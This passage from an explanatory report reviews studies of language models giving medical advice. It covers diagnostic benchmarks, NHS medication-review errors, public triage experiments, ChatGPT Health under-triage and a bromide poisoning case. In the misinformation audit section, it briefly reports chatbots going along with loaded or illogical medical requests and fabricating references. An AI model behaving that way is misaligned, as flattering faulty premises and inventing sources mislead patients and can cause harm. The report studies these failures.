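Another study from April 2026 did make that comparison and found the opposite pattern. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, Brodeur and colleagues used the records of 76 emergency department cases to compare differential diagnoses written by o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, with those written by attending physicians. The physicians who rated the diagnoses didn't know the source of each one. At triage, when the least information was available, the model identified the correct diagnosis or something very close in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the attending physicians. o1-preview is much older than the best models Rao and colleagues tested.

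In the emergency study, Brodeur and colleagues checked whether a list of diagnoses included the right one or came close to it, while Rao and colleagues required the list to match an official one exactly. A model that named the patient's actual disease along with one unnecessary alternative would do well in the emergency study but fail in the other. The emergency study also shows why a human baseline matters, because experienced doctors with the same information scored below the model's 67.1%, which would otherwise look poor.

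The result doesn't show that the model could replace doctors. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) notes that the model relied on text alone, while doctors also use what they see and hear. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey points out that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage patients. A physician's letter to the journal, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, argues that the model's 55-percentage-point lead over physicians in a separate result can't be cleanly attributed to better performance.

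Clinicians' ratings of written records also show that models don't always do worst on the differential diagnosis. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of hospital records for patients with acute poisoning, clinicians gave a DeepSeek model's differential diagnoses a nearly perfect average rating of 4.98. Physicians did better on the current diagnosis, which requires a decision about the individual patient. GPT-5.1 sometimes listed the correct diagnosis among the alternatives but put a different one first.

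## What clinicians find when they classify the errors

Test scores show which questions a model gets wrong, but researchers have to infer the cause from differences between scores. Clinicians can look for the cause more directly by reading the wrong answers. A reviewer decides whether an output is wrong, identifies the mistake and assigns it a cause, such as a false fact or an overlooked detail about the patient. This method works on real patient records, without specially written questions. But the reviewer sees only the finished text and has to guess what produced it.

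Two 2025 studies in which clinicians classified the errors reached opposite conclusions. One attributed most errors to a failure to fit medical knowledge to the patient, and the other to limited medical knowledge. The studies examined different models and tasks, and defined the boundary between knowledge and reasoning differently.

### Medication reviews in English general practice

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could check the prescriptions of real patients in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) for harmful, unnecessary or missing drugs. The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which has about 120 billion parameters. It read each patient's diagnoses, test results and prescriptions in date order, listed any problems and proposed a plan. It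 had no access to a drug reference or guidelines, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training.

The researchers selected 300 patients from the records of 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. For 100 patients, the prescriptions matched a warning rule, for example a beta-blocker for someone with asthma. Another 100 were similar in age and number of drugs but matched no rule, and the last 100 came from the remaining patients without a match. The sample therefore has more complicated cases than a typical doctor's list. The researchers excluded 23 patients because of poor data, which left 277.

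An experienced clinician reviewed these patients together with the model's output and found that 206 needed some intervention. The model flagged all 206, and it wrongly flagged 12 of the other 71. But it identified exactly the right problems in only 121 of the 206 patients, and it proposed a fully appropriate plan for only 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it correctly did not flag, its output was entirely right for 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%.

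### Five causes of failure

The research team then read the faulty outputs and developed categories as they went. They counted 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence where the record left doubt | 51 | Withholding methotrexate without consulting the specialist |
| Guideline applied without regard to the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart drugs in a very frail woman of 80 |
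| Misunderstanding of how UK care works | 30 | Treating two tablet strengths as an accidental duplicate |
| False facts | 25 | Describing an angina drug as an opioid |
| Unsafe steps towards a sensible goal | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive pill before discussing a replacement |

Normand and colleagues classify 25 of the 178 failures (14%) as factual, because the model got a fact wrong, and the other 153 (86%) as contextual. They conclude that the main obstacle to clinical use is how models apply their knowledge, and that larger databases of facts would not remove most of the failures.

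Some of the factual failures would be easy to fix. The model described the angina drug Monomil XL as containing the blood thinner clopidogrel in one case, as a calcium channel blocker in another and as an opioid in a third. An automatic lookup would have corrected all three. In another 11 cases, the model correctly identified that a guideline set a threshold but used a value that contradicted UK guidance.

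An 80-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and documented frailty had stopped taking aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker nine months earlier. The model treated each missing drug as an oversight and recommended restarting all four, an error that a lookup would not have prevented. The advice could have been good for a younger, more robust patient, but the clinician considered the withdrawal appropriate for someone near the end of life.

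Most of the failures would have done little damage if a doctor had followed the advice without checking it. A clinician judged that 48.3% would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. In the one potentially severe case, the model recommended that a woman with heart failure stop verapamil at once because the drug is unsafe in that condition, but it did not account for her taking it to control a fast, irregular heartbeat. Normand and colleagues warn against being too reassured by these figures, since reviews of long-term medication present fewer opportunities for serious harm than emergency decisions do.

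### A worked case: which drug to stop

One patient in the study had heart failure, low blood pressure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can become dangerously fast. The patient took nebivolol, amlodipine, furosemide and spironolactone, which all lower blood pressure. The model correctly concluded that the patient needed less of this treatment, and it recommended stopping nebivolol.

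The argument for stopping nebivolol is that the patient's blood pressure is too low and the drug lowers it. Both facts are correct, but the argument leaves out that nebivolol is a beta-blocker, which also slows the heart. Without it, the atrial fibrillation could speed up and put the patient in hospital. The clinician considered amlodipine the safer drug to withdraw.

Choosing well required considering what else the patient would lose with each drug. The model's recommendation didn't mention nebivolol's second purpose or any uncertainty about the choice. As in the metformin case, the answer didn't account for one of the patient's conditions.

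Unlike Jullien and colleagues, the NHS researchers did not separately test whether the model in this case could state that beta-blockers slow the heart in atrial fibrillation. A model of this size almost certainly could, so the error was probably a failure to apply that fact. The same assumption is less safe for more obscure facts.

### Missing facts among the contextual failures

Some failures that the team classified as contextual involve a fact that the model may not have had. One woman took a 2 mg and a 4 mg tablet of perindopril every morning. The model called this a duplicate and recommended a single 6 mg tablet, which does not exist. The team counted the case as a misunderstanding of how care works, but it also involved a factual error about which tablets are made.

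In another case, the model advised reducing a 68-year-old man's dose of the blood thinner apixaban because of a kidney test result. The guideline requires a further criterion, such as an age over 80 or a body weight under 60 kg. The team described this as applying a threshold too rigidly, but it would fit equally well among the 11 factual failures in which the model got a guideline's threshold wrong.

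Normand and colleagues themselves attribute the 30 failures about UK care to a gap in "base knowledge", because training texts rarely describe local prescribing habits. If those 30 count as knowledge errors, the total rises from 25 to 55, or 31% of all failures. Nine of the overconfidence failures are also ambiguous, because the model overlooked a safety concern, such as the need for folic acid with methotrexate, and it is unclear whether the model knew about it. Adding them brings the knowledge errors to 64, or 36%. The remaining 114 contextual failures would still be the majority, but they would outnumber knowledge errors by less than two to one instead of six to one.

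Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for two other failures, because the prompt contained the relevant rule in each case. One rule was that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose that no single product provides. Yet when a woman was taking 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg ramipril tablets to make up 3.75 mg, the model recommended stopping the smaller one. Another rule was that missing preventive drugs need no action in very frail patients, but the model still recommended restarting the 80-year-old woman's heart drugs.

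In other cases, the prompt may have caused what the team classified as an error. The team told the model to give a specific action that directly resolves the problem, and not to refer to a specialist unless it also stated what needed to happen. In 42 of the 51 overconfidence failures, the model acted before gathering information, and 12 of the 23 failures involving unsafe steps were similar. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have contributed to the overconfidence. Excluding all 54 of these failures and counting the 39 ambiguous ones as knowledge errors leaves 60 contextual failures and 64 knowledge errors. That is an extreme assumption, because the model would surely have made some of the same mistakes under any prompt. But the six-to-one ratio clearly depends a good deal on how the team coded the failures and instructed the model.

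### How the reviewer's position affects the count

The clinician in the NHS study saw the model's output while judging each patient, which probably made agreement more likely. To estimate the effect, the researchers ran the model ten times per patient. A reviewer who ignored the output should agree about equally often with the displayed run and with any other run. The researchers calculated that, because the model's answers varied between runs, such a reviewer would agree with it on whether a patient needed an intervention at most 87.8% of the time. The clinician agreed with the displayed run 95.7% of the time. They treat the difference of 7.9 percentage points as the minimum effect of having seen the output.

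This bias could affect some kinds of error more than others. The study may undercount omissions, because clinicians can see a dangerous recommendation in the model's answer but have to think of a missed problem unprompted.

Clinicians can also disagree about what the right advice is. The researchers selected patients using warning rules from an expert-approved list of prescribing errors. For 22 of 73 patients who matched one of these rules, the clinician saw no need to act on the match. A colleague who followed the rules more closely might have accepted some of the advice that this reviewer rejected as too rigid. Only one clinician reviewed the patients, and the study's main text gives no measure of agreement for the coding of causes.

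### Errors about cause and time

Normand and colleagues compare their result with an audit by Yubin Kim and others. Physicians in that audit attributed 64% to 72% of residual hallucinations to faulty causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge.

An informal test by a physician, reported by the health-industry site HLTH (2026), gives an example of such a failure. A woman with a cough takes enalapril, an ACE inhibitor for high blood pressure. ACE inhibitors are well known for causing a dry cough, but hers began before the first dose, so enalapril can't have caused it. Models still attributed the cough to the drug, and some advised her to stop taking it, which could leave her blood pressure uncontrolled. Gemini 2.5 Pro made this error even though it wrote that "the cough began before she ever took the first dose." Its answer shows that it had not missed the decisive fact, but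 most wrong answers provide no such evidence.

The audit's percentages are harder to interpret. An early version of the study does not yet include them, but it describes how the physicians worked. For each of 20 published hospital cases, five models, including o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to put the events in order, interpret the laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. Seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise then read the answers and marked errors, such as an unsupported condition or time.

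Such labels describe a mistake but not its cause. A model may give an event the wrong date because it misread the record or because it drew a bad inference from it. The choice of tasks also affects which errors appear, since a test that has models write timelines will produce many timing errors. If the later percentages are based on the same cases and labels, they partly reflect that choice.

The annotators also agreed little with one another. The researchers measured agreement by dividing the number of labels two annotators shared by the number of different labels either had used, so 1 means identical labels and 0 means none in common. The average was 0.272 for the type of hallucination and 0.347 for the level of risk. Three annotators who read the same GPT-4o timeline each raised a different objection. One noticed that it left out a stomach operation from six years earlier, another that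 it didn't account for the timing of two visits to the doctor, and the third that it assigned findings to the wrong dates. Heydari and Alavi advise caution about the audit's main result because it comes from one study and one dataset.

In the same project's survey of people who work with these tools, 91.8% said they had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. The project calls the respondents clinicians, but only 23 of the 75 participants were physicians, and most of the others were researchers or data analysts. Respondents most often attributed hallucinations to insufficient or biased training data, followed closely by limits in the models' design. They thus put more weight on what models have learned than the physicians in the audit did, but they were giving opinions rather than analyzing particular errors.

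### Doctors who blamed missing knowledge

Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025), in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They trained it to answer exam questions in English, Italian and Spanish, using examples that included written reasoning based on medical articles from Wikipedia.

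Two doctors read 20 of the model's wrong answers and suggested what to look for. Eleven doctors then examined 75 more outputs in their native languages, with one doctor per output. They judged whether each output used the relevant information in the exam question, whether it contained errors of medical knowledge, and whether it contained errors of logic.

Ferrazzi and colleagues conclude that limited medical knowledge is the main bottleneck. Their error analysis doesn't give the number of outputs that failed on each question, so readers can't tell how much more common this problem was than the others. The 75 outputs were sampled at random and may include correct answers. Only one doctor reviewed each output, so the study couldn't measure agreement between doctors.

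The failures Ferrazzi and colleagues describe resemble those in the NHS study. The model emphasised isolated details over the patient's full history, applied standard diagnostic procedures badly and lacked fine clinical judgement. The information it overlooked was often about how a patient's characteristics interact with a disease. Normand and colleagues would probably have called most of these failures contextual. Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute the most noticeable inconsistencies to difficulty integrating clinical information, which they distinguish from flawed reasoning. This report counts failing to combine known facts as a reasoning error, so part of the disagreement between the two studies is about terminology.

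Ferrazzi and colleagues also ran a training experiment that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the errors. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in several ways and averaged its scores over three exam collections and three languages. The model scored 51.6% when trained on questions and answers alone. Adding written reasoning to the training examples raised the score by 2.7 points to 54.3%, and basing that reasoning on retrieved Wikipedia passages raised it another 2.4 points to 56.7%. These gains don't cleanly separate the effect of reasoning from that of knowledge, because written medical reasoning also contains facts. Still, the experiment gives no sign that missing knowledge held this small model back much more than poor reasoning did.

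### Whether model size explains the disagreement

A small model has less room to store facts, so one would expect more of its errors to come from missing knowledge. The two studies fit this pattern, since gpt-oss-120b has fifteen times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B. The physicians' audit also fits, because the reasoning errors it found came from large commercial models.

But larger models also reason better, and exam scores from Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest that knowledge and reasoning improve together. In English, with two worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3 models' scores rose from 57.2% at 1.7 billion parameters to 74.7% at 32 billion on MedMCQA, which mostly tests isolated facts, and from 57.2% to 84.3% on MedQA, which has far more patient cases. If small models mainly lacked facts, the larger gain should have been on MedMCQA. The two exams differ in other ways, so this is only weak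 evidence.

Normand and colleagues gave the same medication reviews to smaller models. On a scale from 0 to 1, gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.459 and gpt-oss-20b 0.334. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.196, and MedGemma, a version with extra medical training, scored 0.239. The researchers infer that size within a model family and general reasoning ability matter more for this task than medical training. But the comparison favours gpt-oss-120b, because the reference answers came from the clinician's comments on that model's output. Another model would lose points for raising a valid concern that neither gpt-oss-120b nor the clinician had mentioned.

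These scores also don't show why the smaller models failed. The team assigned causes only to the main model's failures, although the abstract states that the failure patterns persisted across models. More reasoning did not clearly help the main model. It scored 0.435 at its highest reasoning setting and 0.459 at the medium one, a difference that could be due to chance.

The tasks differ at least as much as the models. An exam question supplies the information needed to answer it and asks for one option, so a model has far less opportunity than in a medication review to recommend stopping a drug too abruptly or to omit advice to consult a specialist. Even if both studies had tested the same model, the medication reviews would probably have produced more contextual failures. To isolate the effect of size, the same doctors would have to classify the errors of small and large models on the same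 patients. The comparison should include models from 2026, since those in both studies date from 2025.

### Why the cause of an error is hard to assign

Reviewers have to confirm that an error exists before assigning it a cause, especially when software does the first screening. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, a study of answers about European heart guidelines, fewer than half of the instances that software flagged (284 of 606) were true hallucinations. The software was wrong in 235 of the others. In 50, the answer differed from one source but followed another, and in 37 it matched a different version of the guideline.

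When the error is real, the hardest cases to classify are those in which the answer leaves out the decisive fact, as the metformin reply did by never mentioning the woman's kidney function. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* would class this as a "clinical reasoning error" only if the model had recognised the kidney value as evidence, and a reviewer can't tell from the reply whether it had.

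Other schemes would classify the same reply differently. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, a study of patients with digestive symptoms, sorts diagnostic errors into refusal to answer, lack of knowledge, ignored clues, misread clues and inadequate reasoning. A reviewer using this scheme could choose "ignored clues", or "lack of knowledge" if they assumed the model didn't know the limit of 30. A reviewer answering the three questions of Ferrazzi and colleagues would record that the reply failed to use relevant information but made no false medical statement. In the NHS study, the reply would probably count as a guideline applied without regard to the patient.

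Some schemes don't separate wrong facts from wrong conclusions. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) gives each response a single mark for hallucination, which covers both a wrongly stated contraindication and an unsupported conclusion about what caused a symptom. Even an accurate count of these marks can't show whether models lack facts or misuse them.

Having several reviewers reduces the influence of any one person's judgement. In the study of digestive symptoms, two physicians classified the errors, the researchers measured how closely they agreed, and the physicians settled their differences by discussion. But reviewers can agree and still be wrong about the cause. If both assume that a large model must have learned a common contraindication, they will both attribute the error to faulty reasoning.

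Asking the model a paired question would provide better evidence than adding another reader. For example, after the advice to stop nebivolol, a researcher could ask the same model in a separate conversation what might happen if a patient with atrial fibrillation suddenly stopped taking a beta-blocker.

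## What happens when members of the public ask for advice

OpenAI reports that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT for health and wellness advice each week, according to the journal editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). In most of the tests described so far, a researcher or clinician wrote the case given to the model and usually included the decisive facts. A patient at home has to choose which symptoms to mention and then decide what to do with the reply. A bad decision can therefore start with the model, the patient's description, or the patient's reading of the answer.

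### An experiment with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed which of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, was best for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario, and the researchers pooled their lists.

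Each participant read up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a Cohere model that searches the internet before answering) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Each group supplied 600 responses.

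The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, without a human user.

| | Named a relevant condition (%) | Chose the right course of action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8 | 55.5 |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| People using any of the models | under 34.5 | under 44.2 |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people with a chatbot, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. In a summary of the study, Bean and colleagues write that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The data support this for naming the condition but not for deciding where to seek care, on which the groups did not differ measurably. People in all four groups tended to underestimate the urgency of their situation.

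The models' results without users are the most relevant to the question of reasoning. Given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time but chose the right action only 56% of the time. The marking accounts for some of this apparent gap between knowledge and reasoning. A model earned credit for naming any condition on the pooled list, which may include mild explanations as well as the dangerous one, but its course of action had to be exactly the right one of five levels. The researchers also asked for the conditions and the action in separate prompts, so no single answer contained both a correct condition and a wrong action. A count of replies that named the dangerous condition but recommended too little care would be stronger evidence of a gap.

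### Where the correct answers were lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition 95% of the time on average when given the scenario directly, but 69% of the time in conversations with participants. Participants named a relevant condition in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time. The rate was therefore about 26 percentage points lower when the models talked with participants, and it fell by at least another 34 points between the models' replies and the participants' answers.

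The first loss has several causes. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and only seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. A wrong answer to an incomplete message isn't strictly a reasoning error, because the model wasn't given the facts it needed, but a doctor would have asked for them.

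The models made some of the mistakes in the transcripts. In two conversations, the model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. In two others, it wrote at length about a single term, "pre-eclampsia" or "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. One model recommended calling part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

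The second loss occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident".

Thirty transcripts can show what kinds of failure occur but not how common each is. The main results are better evidence of how often people reach a correct answer with a chatbot, at least in written scenarios with models from 2024. The participants weren't ill and received £2.25 each, so they may have tried less hard or thought more calmly than a worried patient would. None of the three models was a reasoning model. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that the team plans a similar study in other countries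 and languages, and over time.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues collected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while the people using that model scored below 20%. They also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, well above the human results. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right action in all ten attempts or in none. Retesting newer models with simulated patients will probably give results that are too favourable and too uniform.

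### Two descriptions of a brain haemorrhage

One scenario described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the space between the brain and the tissues covering it. Two participants told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, one had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised immediate medical attention. The other wrote of a "terrible headache". The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints part of the reply, in which GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room. A person with this haemorrhage who followed that advice could die.

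Bean and colleagues describe the two messages as very similar, but the person who wrote the second didn't say how the headache began. GPT-4o therefore lacked one of the decisive facts, because a headache that reaches full strength suddenly is the classic sign of this haemorrhage. But it had been told of a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, a combination that can also mean meningitis and calls for urgent assessment. Reassurance was the wrong conclusion even from this incomplete description, and GPT-4o could instead have asked about the onset or told the person to go to hospital.

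It was probably a reasoning error, although nobody used a paired probe to test GPT-4o's knowledge of what the three symptoms together can mean. Two conversations are also too few to prove that the wording made the difference. Chatbots' answers are usually partly random, so GPT-4o might have answered the second message differently on another attempt.

### Questions written to attract misinformation

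In *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, Tiller, Marcon and colleagues (2026) chose subjects on which false beliefs are common, whereas the Oxford scenarios had agreed answers and no built-in false beliefs. In February 2025, they asked each of five chatbots ten questions on each of five subjects: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. This produced 250 answers. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, lists the versions as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which was already old.

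Two experts in each subject graded the answers against criteria set in advance. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*, they counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay person to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if followed without professional guidance. They graded 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance.

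The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or unsafe advice. One example in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026) is how much raw milk to drink for health benefits, which assumes there are benefits. A chatbot has to reject that assumption to answer well, but chatbots often go along with faulty requests. The Inquirer also cites an earlier study in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. Other questions in the audit were neutral, such as whether hepatitis B vaccines are effective.

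Jeukendrup, one of the researchers, defends the design in *When AI gets health questions wrong*. He argues that real questions are shaped by fear, headlines and prior beliefs, so a test should include such pressure. That is a good reason to include loaded questions, but it doesn't establish what share of ordinary questions are loaded. The team accepts that its approach may have overstated how common problematic answers are. Chatbots can look far better with different questions. In *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, Siebielec and Raciborski (2026) put 90 multiple-choice questions about vaccination to four chatbots in March 2026. The chatbots answered between 86% and 98% correctly, but they were newer than those in the audit, the format was easier, and vaccines had already been a strong subject in the audit.

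The form of the question also mattered in the audit, where open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, these questions usually required a list, and each item is another chance to recommend something unsafe.

The grades don't distinguish knowledge errors from reasoning errors. The researchers found many fabricated references, which are false facts. They also criticized "false balance", which is closer to faulty inference, because an answer can describe two sides of a dispute accurately and still mislead by giving them equal weight. The audit didn't test the researchers' claim, quoted by BMJ Group, that chatbots "do not reason or weigh evidence". No one acted on the answers, so the grades reflect the experts' opinion of possible harm.

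### Danger signs that ChatGPT Health named and dismissed

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature for the public. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested its *triage*, the decision about how soon a patient needs care, between 9 and 11 January (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as laboratory values. Each of the 60 versions had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether someone had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose among four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now, and explain its choice.

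It *under-triaged* the emergency in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), recommending less urgent care than the doctors' reference answer. In all 33, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The 64 responses came from only four vignettes, covering two conditions.

| Emergency | With laboratory values and other findings | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 under-triaged | 15 of 16 under-triaged |
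| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 under-triaged | 0 of 16 under-triaged |

The explanations combine correct facts with wrong conclusions. The asthma patient had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief, and the carbon dioxide in his blood was slightly high. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that they are tiring. ChatGPT Health correctly called the result "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but discounted it on the grounds that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and that the patient was still speaking in full sentences. Both statements may be true, but a patient needs emergency care when respiratory failure is a serious risk, even if it isn't yet proven. Jullien and colleagues found a similar mistake in their risk items, where models treated an unlikely danger as one that could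 be ignored.

In diabetic ketoacidosis, a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. ChatGPT Health correctly identified "early" or "mild" ketoacidosis from the laboratory values but still advised waiting for an appointment in five of 16 variants. In one explanation, it called the normal potassium and creatinine reassuring. The normal results apparently influenced the advice more than the results that confirmed the emergency. Without any laboratory values, it sent the same patient to the emergency department all 16 times. Five answers to variants of one vignette can't establish a general effect of laboratory values, but they show that missing information did not cause the wrong advice.

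The article quotes selected explanations and gives no count of how many of the 33 named a danger sign. A written explanation may also differ from the process that produced the choice. Still, these examples are more direct evidence than most wrong answers, because the correct fact and the wrong conclusion appear in the same reply.

Other irrelevant or weak information also affected the product. Statements such as a friend's reassurance raised the share of changed recommendations in borderline cases from 3.3% to 13.3%, although nearly all of the recommendations stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable. For a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts, the product showed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 with normal results. The recommended urgency was the same in both versions. This inconsistency is serious for users, but it is weak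 evidence about the model's reasoning because the banner is a platform feature and may depend on a separate filter.

The 52% rate covers only two conditions chosen by the researchers, not emergencies in general. In a supplementary test with strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and aortic tears, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Including those responses would lower the rate to 17%. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the model recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how a condition may develop.

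### The same emergencies in other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, asked how much of this result came from the test itself. They gave the basic variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used either the original wording or a version in a patient's own words, and asked for either a letter or an ordinary written answer. The next table shows the percentage of responses that under-triaged the four emergency vignettes.

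| | Letter (%) | Written answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 16.7 | 35.4 |
| Patient's own words | 20.8 | 50.0 |

When the models answered patients' own words in writing, the rate was close to the original 52%, but the advice itself was less alarming than that figure. For ketoacidosis without laboratory values, the models typically wrote that it looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. Two judge models scored the main recommendation and ignored its conditions, so such a reply could count as "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed two sampled replies of this kind considered them appropriate and safe.

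That doctor also disagreed with the reference answer for the asthma vignettes, which account for 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses. If seeing a doctor the same day is acceptable for a patient who can still speak in full sentences, many of those answers were at most slightly too slow. ChatGPT Health's answers to the ketoacidosis vignettes with laboratory values are harder to defend. All six newer models recommended the emergency department for that patient in every format. But they received only the basic variant, which ChatGPT Health had also answered correctly, so this doesn't prove that they have overcome the problem. In a smaller check with all 16 variants of ketoacidosis without laboratory values, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time and Claude Opus 4.6 only nine times.

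Requiring models to answer with a letter can also create errors. In a separate asthma case that the team wrote with the help of models, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency letter in 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 written answers. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency letter four times and also recommended emergency care in all 25 written answers. A researcher who saw only the letters would conclude that these models couldn't recognise the emergency.

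Fraile Navarro and colleagues stress that each format drew a new response from the model, so a difference between formats may come from the advice as well as the scoring. They also note that in 60% of the written answers to patients' own words, the urgency depended on something the patient still had to check or report. A real conversation would continue after such an answer, but a single-message test ends there. Whether such advice is safe depends on the patient following it, and the Oxford participants often missed the important part of a reply.

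### Warning signs in newer chatbots

Later tests measured both how often chatbots recognised warning signs and how often they recommended too little care. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* evaluates ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on questions about breathing problems. Of 50 high-risk responses from each chatbot, four from ChatGPT-5.5, eight from Gemini and 11 from Grok recommended too little care. More responses missed at least one warning sign, with six from ChatGPT-5.5, 11 from Gemini and 16 from Grok.

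These totals don't show whether the chatbots ignored signs they had recognised. Every under-triaged response may have missed a sign, which would suggest an incomplete reading of the case. Or some responses may have listed all the signs and then advised waiting, as ChatGPT Health did. To find out, the researchers would need to compare the two measures for each response. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports the same measures for ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao, with under-triage in 10.0% to 22.2% of responses, and its totals have the same limitation.

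A chatbot's stated confidence doesn't help the person asking judge whether its advice is right. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots expressed high confidence in 95.6% of all ratings, including all 23 in which they under-triaged a psychiatric emergency. This doesn't show that they were especially overconfident about dangerous errors, because even if confidence were unrelated to accuracy, all 23 errors would carry high confidence about 36% of the time.

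### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a case report that describes actual harm to a patient. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department and said that his neighbour was poisoning him. He began hallucinating and tried to leave, and doctors held him on a psychiatric ward. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, while the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3 mg. Bromide poisoning, or *bromism*, was common in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide salts. The man recovered during a three-week stay.

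Once he was better, he told his doctors how it had started. He had read about the harmful effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride, but found advice only about reducing sodium. He decided to remove the chloride from his diet instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, but not in food, so a statement that is correct about cleaning is dangerous when applied to food. The man told his doctors that he had read in ChatGPT that the swap was possible. They inferred that this was "likely for other purposes, such as cleaning", but they never saw the conversation, so they don't know his exact question, whether he mentioned food, or whether the reply included a warning. They also inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0.

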